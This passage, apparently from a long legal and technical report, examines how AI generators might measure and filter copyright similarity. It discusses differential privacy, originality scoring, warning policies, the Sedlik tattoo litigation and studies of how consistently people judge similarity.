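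Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that copyright cannot be reduced to privacy, because methods like these are too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. They are too strict because the law often allows a work to have a strong influence. Only a model that has seen Odile is likely to produce a parody of her, so a model that has to resemble one that never saw her will almost never do so. Elkin-Koren and colleagues show that a developer can't fix this by defining the safe model for Odile as one that has seen her and borrows only lawfully. The real model also has to stay close to the safe models for every other work, and if any of those ignored Odile, the real model would hardly ever produce the parody.

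The Warhol case shows how the methods can be too lenient. Even if Goldsmith's photograph is removed from the training data, a model trained on Warhol's portraits of Prince could produce output that infringes her copyright by reproducing expression that Warhol took from the photograph.

Cohen says no one actually wants to reduce copyright to privacy, but he accepts both criticisms. He thinks being too lenient is the worse fault, because a definition that lets infringing copies through does not guarantee protection. His own definition, clean-room copyright protection, compares the real model with one whose training data excludes the original and everything derived from it. He proves that differentially private training meets this definition if the data contains at most one item derived from each copyrighted work.

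The guarantee is weak for large datasets. With $\varepsilon = 5$ and data drawing on 200,000 copyrighted works, Cohen's formula limits a user's risk of copying to about 30 million times her risk with the clean model. If her risk with the clean model was one in a billion, the limit is about 3 percent. Cohen thinks a developer could assemble tens of thousands of suitable items at some expense, but he calls it hopeless to assemble enough to train a large general-purpose model.

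A developer that wants to avoid liability can tolerate an AI system that judges similarity too strictly. That strictness matters much more to parodists, whom copyright law is also supposed to serve.

### Access and similarity as games

*The Access–Similarity Lens* (Saha, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models a copyright dispute as two games between a claimant and a developer. In the access game, the developer flips a coin to decide whether to include works containing the claimant's protected expression in the training data. The claimant then examines the model and guesses whether the developer included them. If the claimant's method detects inclusion 90 percent of the time and gives a false positive only 1 percent of the time, a positive result would be strong evidence of access.

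In the similarity game, the claimant tries to recover a work from the model using partial information about it, such as a caption. She wins if the distance between her reconstruction and the original falls below a threshold. A developer can defend itself by showing that no method would do well in either game.

Saha and colleagues played both games with a Llama language model and the image generator Stable Diffusion, after further training each on small collections of text or pictures. They first protected the models with a version of near access-freeness, which rejects outputs that the comparison models would be very unlikely to produce. That protection barely reduced the claimant's success. Differentially private training reduced it substantially but also lowered quality. On a set of Pokémon pictures, for example, one image-quality score fell from 0.812 to 0.729 at the strictest privacy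 setting.

These results depend on which attacks were tested. At that setting $\varepsilon$ was 5, so the theory caps the claimant's success rate in the access game at about 148 times her rate of false accusations. If she accuses falsely 1 percent of the time, the cap is above 100 percent, so it rules nothing out and a better attack might succeed.

The framework does not supply the missing definition either, because someone still has to choose the distance measure and the threshold. The paper uses standard similarity scores, which do not filter out unprotected elements. It also evaluates the model, not individual outputs. Its games could help a court decide whether a model is itself a copy, the question in the Munich case, but they would not determine whether a filter should release a particular picture.

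### Slow courts and missed copies

The case against machine judgment is less persuasive about what should happen instead. Scheffler and colleagues note that the dispute between Google and Oracle over computer code took nearly a decade. The Supreme Court decided it in 2021 on fair use, without settling how far copyright protects that kind of code. A ruling that late cannot undo the harm from a copied picture. Because most artists never discover the copying, leaving the judgment to courts means in practice that nobody judges most outputs.

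Releasing every output is also a decision. Vyas and colleagues think a model that produced copyrighted material 1 percent of the time would very likely be unacceptable. At that rate, a model making ten million pictures a day would produce 100,000 copies a day, far more than any court system could judge.

Opponents of filters can reply that a single ruling, such as one about Darth Vader, would guide every image company. They can also accept a program that blocks exact copies, since matching them takes little judgment. That concession gives supporters much of what they want. The two sides would then disagree mainly about outputs that resemble a work without reproducing it, and about users who have a right to the copy.

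*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* proposes another way to protect users while leaving the decision to courts. The developer would pay for a user's infringing output if the copied work appeared too often in the training data. Experts for both sides could examine the data and testify, and nobody would have to reconstruct what the user was thinking. Some companies already offer to cover their users' copyright costs, but with conditions. OpenAI's terms in June 2025, for example, excluded outputs that the user had modified.

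Cohen's policy would protect the user who asked for a cheerful cartoon mouse and got Odile, and it would give the developer a reason to clean its data. It would do less for Odile's artist, who would have to find the tote bags and sue before she could collect anything.

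## The case for measuring and warning without deciding

Several groups of lawyers and computer scientists have developed ways to measure how closely an output resembles an earlier work without ruling on whether it infringes. Their methods fit a rule with three outcomes. A system would block near copies, release outputs that share only generic elements with earlier works, and warn the user about anything in between. The warning would include the earlier work so the user could compare the two. Some coding assistants already do something similar when a suggestion matches public code. A court would still decide any dispute.

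### Which resemblances count as evidence

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, by a group of computer scientists and legal scholars, asks developers to estimate the infringement risk of outputs and explains which of the signals researchers already collect are relevant. Which signals are relevant depends on how much protected expression the earlier work contains. Like the jewelled bee pin, a news report or a standard product photograph gets "thin" protection, so only verbatim or nearly verbatim copying infringes. A novel or a cartoon character gets "thick" protection, so a paraphrase or a new drawing can infringe too.

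| What a test finds | Evidence of infringement? |
|---|---|
| The model continues a passage word for word, often for 50 to 100 tokens or more | Yes, even if the protection is thin |
| An image matches one photograph in pose, lighting, background and framing | Yes, even if the protection is thin |
| A paraphrase keeps a novel's characters, relationships and plot | Yes, if the protection is thick |
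| A recognizable character appears, though the prompt didn't name it and no training image matches | Yes, if the protection is thick |
| The model knows titles, authors' names or short quotations | No |
| The model recites phone numbers | No: they are facts |
| The model reproduces the blank mannequin that shops use to display T-shirts | Probably not: it has become generic |

Tests of memorization therefore make mistakes in both directions. They count the phone numbers and the mannequin, and they miss the redrawn character.

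The paper proposes that a developer ask four questions about any output: whether it is substantially similar to protected expression, whether the similarity is literal, whether it persists across different prompts, and whether similar outputs would arise without access to the work. The first question is the legal test itself, so the list doesn't make the hardest judgment any easier. The last two concern the model more than the individual output. A developer can answer them only by running many prompts or training a second model, which suits a later audit better than a filter. They are still worth asking, because a generator that draws Super Mario in response to many different prompts needs fixing, however a court would rule on any one picture. The paper likewise treats benchmark results as signals that a developer should act, not as findings of infringement.

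They also want researchers to report how much help a model had in reproducing a work. One team extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* by prompting a model with other passages from the book. Getty Images got Stable Diffusion to reproduce its trademark with prompts that copied the exact structure of real Getty captions. Such tests show that copying is possible with effort, but they are weak evidence of what an ordinary user will get.

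### Measuring how common an expression is

Any system that releases generic resemblances has to recognize what is generic. Hacohen and colleagues propose using generative models for this. A model tends to produce whatever was common in its training data, which they call "data-driven bias". An element that it readily reproduces is therefore probably generic and deserves little protection. *Copyright Regenerated* (Hacohen and Elkin-Koren, 2024) makes a similar proposal to lawyers.

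Hacohen and colleagues trained an image model only on pictures of two or ten circles. It learned to draw other numbers of circles but still favoured two and ten. They then erased parts of existing pictures and had Stable Diffusion fill the gaps. When they erased a dog from a bench, the model drew an empty bench. When they erased the apple that hides the man's face in Magritte's *The Son of Man*, it usually drew a face, even when given the painting's title. Faces are common in pictures and floating apples are not, which suggests that the apple is an original element.

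They also tested idioms on GPT-2, an early language model. After "put words in someone's", it gave "mouth" a probability of 0.74. After "play it by", its most likely next word was "yourself", with a probability of 0.37.

That last result is a problem for the method, because GPT-2 scores the last word of "play it by ear" as unusual even though nobody can own the stock phrase. It would be more serious to treat a famous work as generic because a model reproduces it easily. The model may do so because its training data contains thousands of copies, and fame alone does not make a work generic. Hacohen and colleagues accept that developers might have to remove duplicates and pirated material and keep the data up to date. They offer the scores as evidence for courts, the Copyright Office and people negotiating licences, and reject rigid filters.

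Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, turn the idea into a formula. To score a picture $c$, they generate $n$ pictures $y_1, \dots, y_n$ from a general prompt such as "a mouse" and average its distance $d$ from them:

$$\text{originality}(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(c, y_i)$$

A picture gets a high score if it differs from those the prompt usually produces. A generator can avoid distinctive pictures by making several drafts, scoring each against the others and releasing the one with the lowest score.

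Suppose the system draws three ordinary mice and Odile. If the ordinary mice are 0.2 apart and Odile is 0.6 from each of them, each ordinary mouse scores $(0.2 + 0.2 + 0.6)/3 \approx 0.33$ and Odile scores 0.6. The user gets an ordinary mouse without anyone having to find the comic strip first.

But suppose the model has learned Odile so well that three of the four drafts show her, each 0.1 from the others. Then each drawing of her scores about 0.27, the ordinary mouse scores 0.6, and the generator releases Odile. Chiba-Okabe and Su found a similar problem with the prompt "an Italian plumber". The prompt tended to produce pictures resembling Mario, so a picture of Mario scored as less original than the generator's typical output.

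Their practical system, PREGen, tries to get around this. A language model rewrites the user's prompt to remove references to the character and then writes 20 variations of the result. The generator makes an image from each variation and releases the most generic one. Chiba-Okabe and Su tested PREGen on 50 well-known characters with three image generators, and used GPT-4o to check whether each character appeared. The table gives the share of characters that appeared, as a range across the three generators.

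| Prompt | No intervention | Rewriting only | PREGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The character's name | 56–83% | 3–13% | 1–7% |
| A description without the name | 27% | 1–3% | 0–2% |

Rewriting accounts for most of the improvement. Both methods also gave the generator the name of the character to avoid. Chiba-Okabe and Su assumed that something would supply this name, which is realistic for Batman but not for Odile.

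The pictures also matched the user's descriptions less closely. On one generator, the score for this match fell from 0.82 with no intervention to 0.73 with rewriting and 0.69 with PREGen. A service could soften this loss by offering the generic version as an alternative and explaining why, instead of silently substituting it.

### The rule applied to three pictures

Suppose an image service has Odile's strip in its database, and the user asks again for a cheerful cartoon mouse by the sea. For each draft, the service finds the closest earlier work, calculates a similarity score and lists the shared features. It then draws 40 other mice from the same prompt and counts how many have each feature. The numbers in this example are invented.

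| Draft | Similarity score | Shared features | Mice with those features | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odile's own picture with the colours shifted | 0.97 | Everything but the colours | Not needed | Block |
| A mouse on a beach with a teapot for a hat | 0.61 | The teapot hat | 0 of 40 | Warn |
| A mouse in oilskins with a lantern, beside a lighthouse | 0.83 | Coat, lantern, lighthouse | At least 25 of 40 for each | Release |

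The generic lighthouse picture has a higher similarity score than the doubtful teapot picture, so no single threshold could flag the teapot and let the lighthouse through. When the service warns the user, it shows her Odile, points out the teapot and explains that it hasn't decided whether the resemblance is unlawful. A parodist can carry on, because she chose the teapot on purpose. A tote-bag seller learns that there is an artist to ask. The strip's own artist and a licensed publisher would still be blocked from making near copies unless the service had verified their rights.

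Releasing the lighthouse mouse carries some risk, because this rule counts features one at a time and the strip's artist may own the combination.

Whether a warning is better than a block depends on what the mistakes cost. As before, $p$ is the chance of infringement, $L$ the loss from an infringing picture and $b$ the cost of a wrongful block. Let $a$ be the annoyance of a warning, and $s$ the share of infringing pictures that users publish despite one. The expected costs are:

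| Outcome | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Release | $pL$ |
| Warn | $a + spL$ |
| Block | $(1-p)b$ |

Suppose $L$ is $500 and $b$ is 10 cents, as before, a warning costs 1 cent, and half of the infringing pictures go out despite the warning. Warning is then the cheapest option only if the chance of infringement is between about 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 2,800. Above that range the service should block, even when the picture is almost certainly lawful. If a wrongful block costs $50, perhaps because a parodist loses a commission, the range extends up to 1 in 6. The case for the middle view therefore depends on wrongful blocks being expensive and on some users acting on the warnings. If no users did, $s$ would be 1 and warning would always cost more than releasing the picture.

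The service would also have to estimate $p$, and a similarity score of 0.61 doesn't mean a 61 percent chance of infringement. Converting scores into probabilities would take a large set of decided cases, and courts have decided very few about AI outputs.

### Telling the user where the resemblance came from

A warning is more useful if the user can see whether her prompt or the model caused the resemblance. In *Prompt-Character Divergence*, Wang and Haverals measure this by subtracting a picture's similarity to the prompt from its similarity to a character's name. A high result suggests the model drifted toward the character by itself. They tested the measure on three open image generators and ten characters, and three people judged whether each picture resembled the character.

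For one generator, 77 of the 100 highest-scoring pictures resembled the character, as did 20 of the 100 lowest-scoring ones. If a service had warned users about the top half, about three-quarters of the warnings would have been right, and it would have missed about a fifth of the resemblances. Some of the pictures that resembled the character came from vague prompts, so a filter that looked only for characters' names in prompts would have missed them.

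Wang and Haverals's measure agreed with the human judges less closely than GPT-4.1-mini did when used as an ordinary classifier. But in a pilot with only ten experienced users, the measure scored 4.3 for helping people understand the model's behaviour, against 2.9 for the classifier. One participant complained that the classifier gave a percentage without explaining it. The measure can confuse similar characters, such as Mario and Luigi. It also needs a character's name to compare with, so it would suit famous characters better than Odile.

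### Records of how a work was made

The earlier work may be partly AI-generated, in which case US law protects only the human contribution. *Copyright Litigation After Generative AI* (Noti-Victor, 2026) points out that nobody can identify that contribution by looking at the work. A court would need the prompts, drafts and edits, which Noti-Victor expects to make lawsuits slower and more expensive. He proposes that claimants who can't produce these records should have to show a higher degree of similarity, and that the Copyright Office should store the records.

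Noti-Victor's argument gives a service another reason for caution, because the service can't filter a reference work properly without knowing how the artist made it. He also opposes a test that would catch only identical copies, so he would probably not want courts to treat the near-copy block as the limit of infringement. A service could help by letting users keep their drafts, prompts and warnings as creation records.

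Legal scholars have also suggested ways to reduce the number of doubtful outputs. Developers could remove duplicates from the training data and replace characters' names in captions with general descriptions, so that a model would learn about cartoon dogs from pictures of Snoopy. The Copyright Office could keep a register of artists who don't want their names to work as prompts. A service could refuse prompts that name only one character but allow those that combine more than one, since the results are more likely to be parodies. That last rule is crude, because a tote-bag seller could get around it by adding a second name.

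### What a warning does to liability

Developers have a legal reason not to measure resemblance, because the measurements might be used against them. In October 2025, a federal judge let music publishers pursue a claim that Anthropic contributed to its users' copying of lyrics. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025), the publishers alleged that Anthropic built guardrails after detecting specific copies, received a notice whenever a user triggered them, and studied the cases in which they failed. Anthropic denied this, but the judge had to accept the allegations as true at that stage and found them sufficient to show that the company knew about the copying. A service that issued warnings would create similar evidence every day.

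The Supreme Court's March 2026 decision on internet providers, which Midjourney relies on, greatly weakened this argument. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), Cox had received notice of more than 160,000 instances of alleged infringement by its subscribers. It had warned some subscribers and suspended others, and a jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. The Court held that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. The law firm Sterne Kessler predicts in *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music* that the ruling will also limit such claims against AI companies. A warning would also be poor evidence that a company encouraged copying.

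However, Cox carried other people's files, while an image generator makes the picture itself. If a court holds the developer directly responsible, as the Munich court held OpenAI responsible for lyrics, the *Cox* ruling doesn't help. The developer's knowledge would then affect the damages, because wilful infringement raises the statutory maximum from $30,000 to $150,000 per work. A claimant would want the log showing that the service flagged a picture as possibly too similar and released it anyway. The developer could answer that it warned the user and blocked the pictures it was confident were too similar.

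A warning also means the user can no longer call the copying an innocent mistake. But she would have been liable for the tote bags anyway, and the warning gives her a chance not to print them. The more serious worry is that developers would use warnings as disclaimers. If a company's promise to cover its users' copyright costs ended whenever it issued a warning, the company would have a reason to put one on every picture. The promise would have to still apply after a warning, at least for users who had not asked for the character.

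Users would also learn to ignore warnings if they saw too many. Suppose a service makes ten million pictures a day, one in 100,000 infringes, and the service warns about one in 1,000. It would issue 10,000 warnings a day, and at most 100 would concern infringing pictures. The service could issue fewer by warning users only when they download or publish a picture, since they discard most drafts. Even a warning that the tote-bag seller ignored would help Odile's artist if she found the bags and sued, because the log would show that he had seen her picture before he printed the bags.

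## Do human experts agree on what is too similar?

To set a checker's threshold, a developer needs pairs of works that people have already judged to be too similar or not. If qualified people often disagree about the same pair, the developer has to choose whose judgments the checker should follow.

No published study appears to have measured how often copyright lawyers agree when they judge the same pairs of works independently. The closest evidence comes from a lawsuit over a tattoo and a few experiments on lay people.

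### A traced portrait

In 1989 the photographer Jeffrey Sedlik took a portrait of the jazz trumpeter Miles Davis with his fingers raised to his lips, as if to say "Shh!" Sedlik arranged the fingers to suggest musical notes. He also adjusted Davis's hair, chose his clothes and jewellery, and directed his expression.

In 2017 Katherine Von Drachenberg, a tattoo artist known as Kat Von D, tattooed the portrait on the arm of a friend who played the trumpet. The friend had sent her studio the photograph, which she traced on a light box to make a stencil. She transferred the stencil to his skin and shaded the image by hand with the photograph hanging beside her. According to the January 2026 appeal opinions in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg*, published on FindLaw, her shop advertised the tattoo as "100% exactly the same as the reference".

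| Feature of the photograph | Where it came from | In the tattoo? |
|---|---|---|
| Davis's facial features | Davis himself | Yes |
| Position of the fingers | Sedlik arranged them | Yes |
| Expression | Sedlik encouraged it | Yes |
| Dark, wavy hair around the face | Sedlik directed the styling | Yes, with altered waves and highlights |
| Shadows and highlights on the face and hands | Sedlik's lighting | Yes, with added shading |
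| Angle, position and focus | Sedlik chose them | Yes |
| Clothing | Sedlik chose it | No |

The tattoo also lacks the photograph's black background and Sedlik's reflection in Davis's eyes.

Sedlik sued, and the case went to trial in January 2024. The jurors examined the tattoo on the friend's arm. They found that four social media posts showing the photograph itself were fair use, and that the tattoo, a preparatory sketch and four other posts were not substantially similar to the photograph.

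The jurors gave no reasons, but one can defend their verdict. Nobody owns Davis's face, and a photographer's copyright in a portrait mainly covers the selection and arrangement of elements that are unprotected individually. Von Drachenberg testified that she had changed several of these elements, for instance by altering the hair to give a sense of movement. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict and inferred that the jury thought she had copied only unprotected elements.

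That inference is hard to accept because, as the table shows, most of what the tattoo kept came from Sedlik. Some tattoo artists who filed a brief in the appeal thought the change of medium explained every difference they saw between the two works. Von Drachenberg herself admitted at trial that the main features were "very similar".

### The appeal and the rehearing

Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Raises Doubts About Kat Von D Tattoo Copyright Win* (2025) reports that when three Ninth Circuit judges heard the appeal in July 2025, Judge Kim Wardlaw said she was "struggling" to understand the verdict. She thought the tattoo was the same photograph in a different medium. The panel still upheld the verdict on January 2, 2026, because Sedlik had to pass the intrinsic test to win, and the court does not second-guess a jury's overall impression of two works.

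Wardlaw and Judge Anthony Johnstone wrote separate opinions and joined each other's. Both would have found that the tattoo infringed, and both blamed the intrinsic test for the result. The third judge, Salvador Mendoza, joined neither opinion. Two experienced judges therefore disagreed with the whole jury, which had seen the same pictures and heard the witnesses in person.

Wardlaw mainly objected that the test contradicts the copyright statute. The statute denies protection to any "concept", yet the jurors had to compare the "total concept and feel" of the two works. She also worried that when works are in different media, people with no training in either medium may miss copying that careful analysis would reveal, or may feel that a photograph and a tattoo are never alike.

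According to Johnstone, "total concept and feel" referred to an original combination of ordinary elements in the greeting-card case of 1970. Courts later moved that analysis into the extrinsic test, leaving only a juror's personal impression in the intrinsic test. Johnstone warned that two juries could reach opposite results on the same evidence. He thought courts should still generally defer to juries, but give them a proper legal rule to apply.

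On June 9, 2026, Chief Judge Murguia (2026) announced that a majority of the court's active judges had voted to rehear *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* before a larger panel. The order vacated the original panel's January opinion, which no longer has legal force.

PetaPixel (2026), a photography news site that sides with Sedlik, called the two-part test "a flawed evaluation". The Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade body, wants to keep the intrinsic test. It argued in a June 30 brief, *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026), that courts have used the test successfully for decades and that lawyers know how it works. Its members include Disney and Universal, which are suing Midjourney, but studios are often defendants in copyright cases too.

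Scholars are also divided, and can agree that a test is bad but disagree on who should win under a better one. In the Ninth Circuit's *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026), Judge Johnstone quotes the law professor Bruce Boyden, who wrote that copyright scholars almost universally consider "total concept and feel" a horrible test. Boyden and a colleague filed a brief supporting neither side, while another group of copyright scholars backed Von Drachenberg, according to IPPI's *Oct. 6 Panel on Sedlik* (2026).

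Sedlik's lawyers want judges to decide more of the case. *Major Change in Copyright Law?*, an episode of his law firm's podcast, Law Disrupted, describes a standard under which a judge would decide which elements copyright protects before the case reached a jury. Jurors would then decide only whether the defendant had materially copied those elements. Law360 reported that the larger panel heard the case on September 29, and the panel had apparently not ruled by early December. Experts interviewed for Robertson's *US Ninth Circuit en banc review could reshape copyright intrinsic test* (2026) expected that the panel might change or abandon the intrinsic test.

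### Why court outcomes make poor training labels

Using decided cases as the right answers would not reliably avoid these disagreements. A developer who collected such cases in February 2026 would have recorded the tattoo as "not similar", a label supported by a federal appeals court ruling, but by June that ruling no longer stood. A checker would release the tattoo if it copied the jury's judgment but block it if it copied Wardlaw and Johnstone's.

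Court records from the Ninth Circuit may also lean toward findings of no infringement. Johnstone points out that the court has reversed juries that wrongly found infringement, which it can do because judges can apply the extrinsic test themselves. It has never reversed a jury that found no infringement under the intrinsic test.

Suppose 100 cases go to trial, half the defendants infringed, and juries wrongly decide one in ten cases in each group. They wrongly find infringement five times and wrongly clear five infringers. If appeals correct all the wrongful findings of infringement and none of the wrongful clearances, the final record has 45 findings of infringement, all correct, and 55 clearances, five of them wrong. A checker trained on that record would learn to release too much.

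The collections are also small. One study of music compared listeners and algorithms with the outcomes of 40 decided cases. Courts found infringement in 18 of them and no infringement in 22, so a program that always predicted no infringement would match the courts 55 percent of the time. The margin of error on that figure is about plus or minus 15 percentage points, so a method would have to match about 29 of the 40 outcomes before anyone could be confident that it did better than always predicting no infringement. With 400 cases, the margin would shrink to about 5 points.

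The outcome of a court case can also depend on something other than similarity, such as whether the defendant had heard the claimant's song. A developer would have to read each ruling to find out which issue decided the case.

Decided cases probably exaggerate how much people disagree. Parties tend to settle or drop the obvious cases, so mostly doubtful ones reach a jury. Most pictures from an image generator resemble no particular work, and few people would argue about them. Even in the tattoo case, both sides agreed that the posts showing the photograph itself were substantially similar to it, but they disagreed about the traced version.

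### Facts that change how alike two works look

Under US law, jurors are supposed to judge similarity by comparing only the two works. But by then they have usually heard how the claimant made her work and whether the defendant copied it. In *Judging Similarity*, Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan (2014) tested whether people can ignore such facts.

In one experiment, 152 people recruited online rated the similarity of eight pairs of images from 1 (least similar) to 7. The researchers told one group that the later artist had copied the earlier work, and the other group that the later artist had not known about it. They instructed everyone to consider only the works themselves. The average rating was 4.61 in the group told about copying and 4.28 in the other.

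The effect varied a lot between pairs. A pair labelled "American Gothic" scored almost the same in both groups, while the score for one pair of rugs rose from 3.51 to 4.20. Only two of the eight pairs, both of them rugs, showed a statistically significant difference individually. The difference across the other six pairs combined was borderline (p = 0.068).

In another experiment, 493 people each rated one pair of photographs for similarity from 1 to 10. They first read instructions like those juries receive, which explained that a finding of similarity could make the copier liable. Some also learned that the original photographer had spent two months designing and setting up the shot, while others learned that it had taken ten minutes. The Supreme Court ruled in the phone book case that copyright does not reward hard work, so the time spent should not have affected the ratings.

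| Rating | Original took ten minutes | Original took two months |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| 5 or lower | 25.9% | 17.4% |
| 6 to 8 | 54.0% | 53.9% |
| 9 or 10 | 20.1% | 28.7% |

The extra labour made the copy look more similar. Some participants read instead that the copy had cut sales of the original by more than 60 percent, and this made no difference to their ratings.

The evidence on labour is weaker than it looks. After seeing their first results, Balganesh and colleagues dropped the questions about sales and recruited more people for the labour comparison. Choosing where to add participants after seeing some of the data makes a chance finding more likely, and the result was only moderately significant (p = 0.03). The test of lost sales had 141 participants, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

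The variation within each column may be the more important finding for a developer. Everyone in the ten-minute group saw the same two photographs and had the same information, yet a quarter gave a rating of 5 or lower and a fifth gave 9 or 10. If you picked two people from that group at random, the chance that one rated in the low range and the other in the high range would be about one in ten. Learning about the photographer's labour moved the average by only half a point.

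Even a half-point difference in ratings could affect a trial. Suppose a juror would vote "similar" after giving a rating of 6 or more. Eight people chosen at random from the ten-minute group would all start out voting "similar" about 9 percent of the time, compared with about 22 percent for the two-month group. This is only an illustration, since real jurors discuss the evidence and change their minds, and no court has tied the legal standard to a number on a scale.

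The participants never decided whether the similarity was substantial. Balganesh and colleagues point out that "substantial" could reasonably mean anything from "not trivial" to "high", so two people who agreed exactly about how alike two photographs were might still disagree about infringement. Judges have struggled to define the word more precisely. The Ninth Circuit once published a model jury instruction on substantial similarity but withdrew it, and in 2014 no federal appeals court offered one.

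Balganesh and colleagues think a real trial could distort ratings further, because jurors meet the artist and hear about the copier's motives. But they accept that jurors take more care than people filling in an online survey, and that the amount of evidence might reduce the effect of any single fact. They also describe a related problem in an earlier music experiment, where listeners asked to compare two compositions ended up comparing the recorded performances.

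Publishing the study also led to a disagreement about copyright. On legal advice, the journal would not print all the images for fear of infringement. The three authors, all law professors, "vehemently" disagreed and thought printing them was clearly fair use.

### Judging the same picture when AI made it

People who label examples for a checker will often know that an AI system made one of the works, which may affect their answers. In *AI Artists on the Stand* (UC Irvine Law Review, 2025), Avery and Schuster asked people to judge a dispute over works that arguably infringed an existing copyright. All participants saw the same pictures, but some read that the company had hired a human designer to make them, and others read that it had used a generative AI system.

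Participants who thought AI had made the pictures were more likely to find them substantially similar to the original, to find infringement and to recommend suing. They also favoured harsher penalties and found the same pictures less beautiful and less creative. Avery and Schuster claim that this attitude changes legal judgments about identical works, but not that it is wrong.

One possible explanation is that people assume AI systems copy. In the experiment on image pairs, telling people that an artist had copied raised their ratings, and the words "generative AI" might have a similar effect. If so, participants treated a picture's source as evidence of copying and let that evidence affect their view of similarity, although the law treats copying and similarity as separate questions. Dislike of AI could produce the same results, and comparing identical pictures under two labels can't show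 which explanation is right.

A checker trained on such judgments would be stricter with AI pictures than with human ones. It would block more pictures, but nobody would notice the bias from its results, because a generator's checker sees only AI pictures. Mixing human and AI works and hiding which is which from the labellers would remove most of this bias, at least when they can't guess.

The trade press has polled readers on the pictures in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a lawsuit by artists against makers of image generators. Anyone who answers a poll about that case knows that one of the pictures came from an AI system. Respondents also choose whether to take part, and people with strong opinions about AI are probably more likely to do so. Such a poll can illustrate how reasonable people might see the pictures differently, but it can't show how often experts disagree.

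### Does disagreement make a machine's verdict worthless?

If human judgments vary this much, one could conclude that any machine verdict is arbitrary, because the developer's choice of threshold decides thousands of doubtful cases that have no right answer. But if the result of a lawsuit depends partly on who is on the jury, one could also argue that a program that always treats the same pair of pictures the same way would be an improvement.

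Some arithmetic helps here. Let $q$ be the share of qualified people who would call a particular pair of works too similar. Two of them, chosen at random, agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

A checker that always gives the majority's answer agrees with a randomly chosen person with probability

$$\max(q,\ 1-q)$$

Suppose an image generator makes two pictures that resemble the comic-strip mouse Odile, and an AI checker calls both too similar. The first is an existing picture of Odile with the colours shifted. If 98 percent of qualified people would call it too similar, two of those qualified people picked at random will agree 96 percent of the time, and the checker will match a person 98 percent of the time. The second shows a mouse on a beach wearing Odile's teapot as a hat. If 55 percent would call it too similar, two people will agree only about half the time, and the checker will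 match a person 55 percent of the time.

If nine outputs in ten were like the recoloured picture and one in ten like the teapot mouse, two people would agree about 92 percent of the time, and the checker would agree with a person about 94 percent of the time. A developer could truthfully advertise that its checker agreed with experts more often than the experts agreed with each other. But the checker would score higher only because it always sides with the majority, which would not make it a better judge. On the teapot mouse, no checker could match people more than 55 percent of the time, so a low score there would mostly reflect disagreement among people.

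A program that gave the same answer every time would help users and artists by letting them learn roughly where it drew the line. A developer can also test it in a way that nobody can test a jury, by submitting the same pictures twice and changing only one irrelevant fact, such as whether the photographer took ten minutes or two months. Better still, the developer can withhold such facts so that they cannot affect the answer. The participants in *Judging Similarity* apparently could not ignore them when instructed to.

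However, withholding information makes filtration harder, because a checker needs outside facts such as the old engraving behind Odile's pose. A checker trained on human ratings may also absorb the raters' biases, even if it never sees the facts that caused them.

Consistent mistakes can also do more damage than inconsistent ones. If one jury wrongly decides that the red stitches on Odile's ear are a stock device, her artist loses one case, but a checker that makes the same mistake lets through every user's copy of the stitches until someone notices. A developer can then correct the mistake everywhere at once, whereas a jury's mistake may be impossible to correct, as Sedlik found.

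On balance, expert disagreement is a good reason not to issue verdicts on pictures like the teapot mouse, where a consistent answer would hide the split, but it does not justify releasing a clear case like the recoloured picture. It is hard to tell which pictures are clear cases. Before the trial, many developers would probably have counted a traced tattoo as one. A system that warns users about doubtful pictures would therefore benefit from an estimate of how divided people are, which a single score does not provide.

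### A test that could settle it

The experiments so far used lay people, and none measured whether experts given the same information would agree with each other. Testing this would be affordable. Researchers could collect 300 pairs, each an earlier work and a later one. Some would be near copies, some would share only generic elements, and most would be doubtful. Fifteen copyright lawyers, some who usually represent claimants and some who usually represent defendants, would judge every pair independently. At five minutes a pair, each lawyer would need 25 hours. At $500 an hour, the judging would cost less than $200,000.

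The lawyers should not know whether a person or an AI system made the later work. For half the pairs, they should receive a sheet listing the elements that are in the public domain or standard in the genre. They should also judge 30 of the pairs again a month later, because a lawyer's answers aren't a reliable target for a checker if she often contradicts them.

Raw agreement would be misleading. If two lawyers each call 20 percent of pairs too similar, they will agree on 68 percent of pairs by chance alone. Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

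$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the lawyers agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If the two lawyers agreed on 84 percent of pairs, kappa would be $(0.84 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68) = 0.5$, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

If the lawyers agreed strongly about a type of output, and a checker agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other, it would be reasonable to let the checker block that type automatically. If their agreement on a type stayed close to chance even with the information sheets, a blocking threshold for it would reflect little more than the developer's preferences. If the sheets raised agreement sharply, that would mean the lawyers had disagreed mostly because they lacked facts, and a checker would need the same facts before anyone could trust its verdicts.

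The same pairs should also go to a panel of lay people, because the Ninth Circuit's intrinsic test currently leaves the final judgment to ordinary observers. Lawyers might agree with each other and still disagree with the public, much as the two appeal judges disagreed with the jury. The developer would then have to decide which group the checker should follow. If the court drops the intrinsic test when it rehears *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg*, it would be better to follow lawyers who analyse protected elements. If it keeps the test, a checker that follows lawyers would sometimes block pictures that a jury would clear.

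## How well automated scores track human and legal judgments

Nobody appears to have run a test like that. Researchers who build similarity checkers have instead compared their scores with labels that were easy to get, mostly other people's ratings of how alike two pictures looked or the researchers' own judgments. Some of the resulting accuracies are above 90 percent, but they mean less than they seem to, and the published figures are detailed enough to show why.

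### Counting shared words

The simplest way to compare two texts is to look for runs of words that appear in both. A run of $n$ consecutive words is an n-gram. A filter can block any output that shares a long enough n-gram with a reference work, but changing a single word breaks the run.

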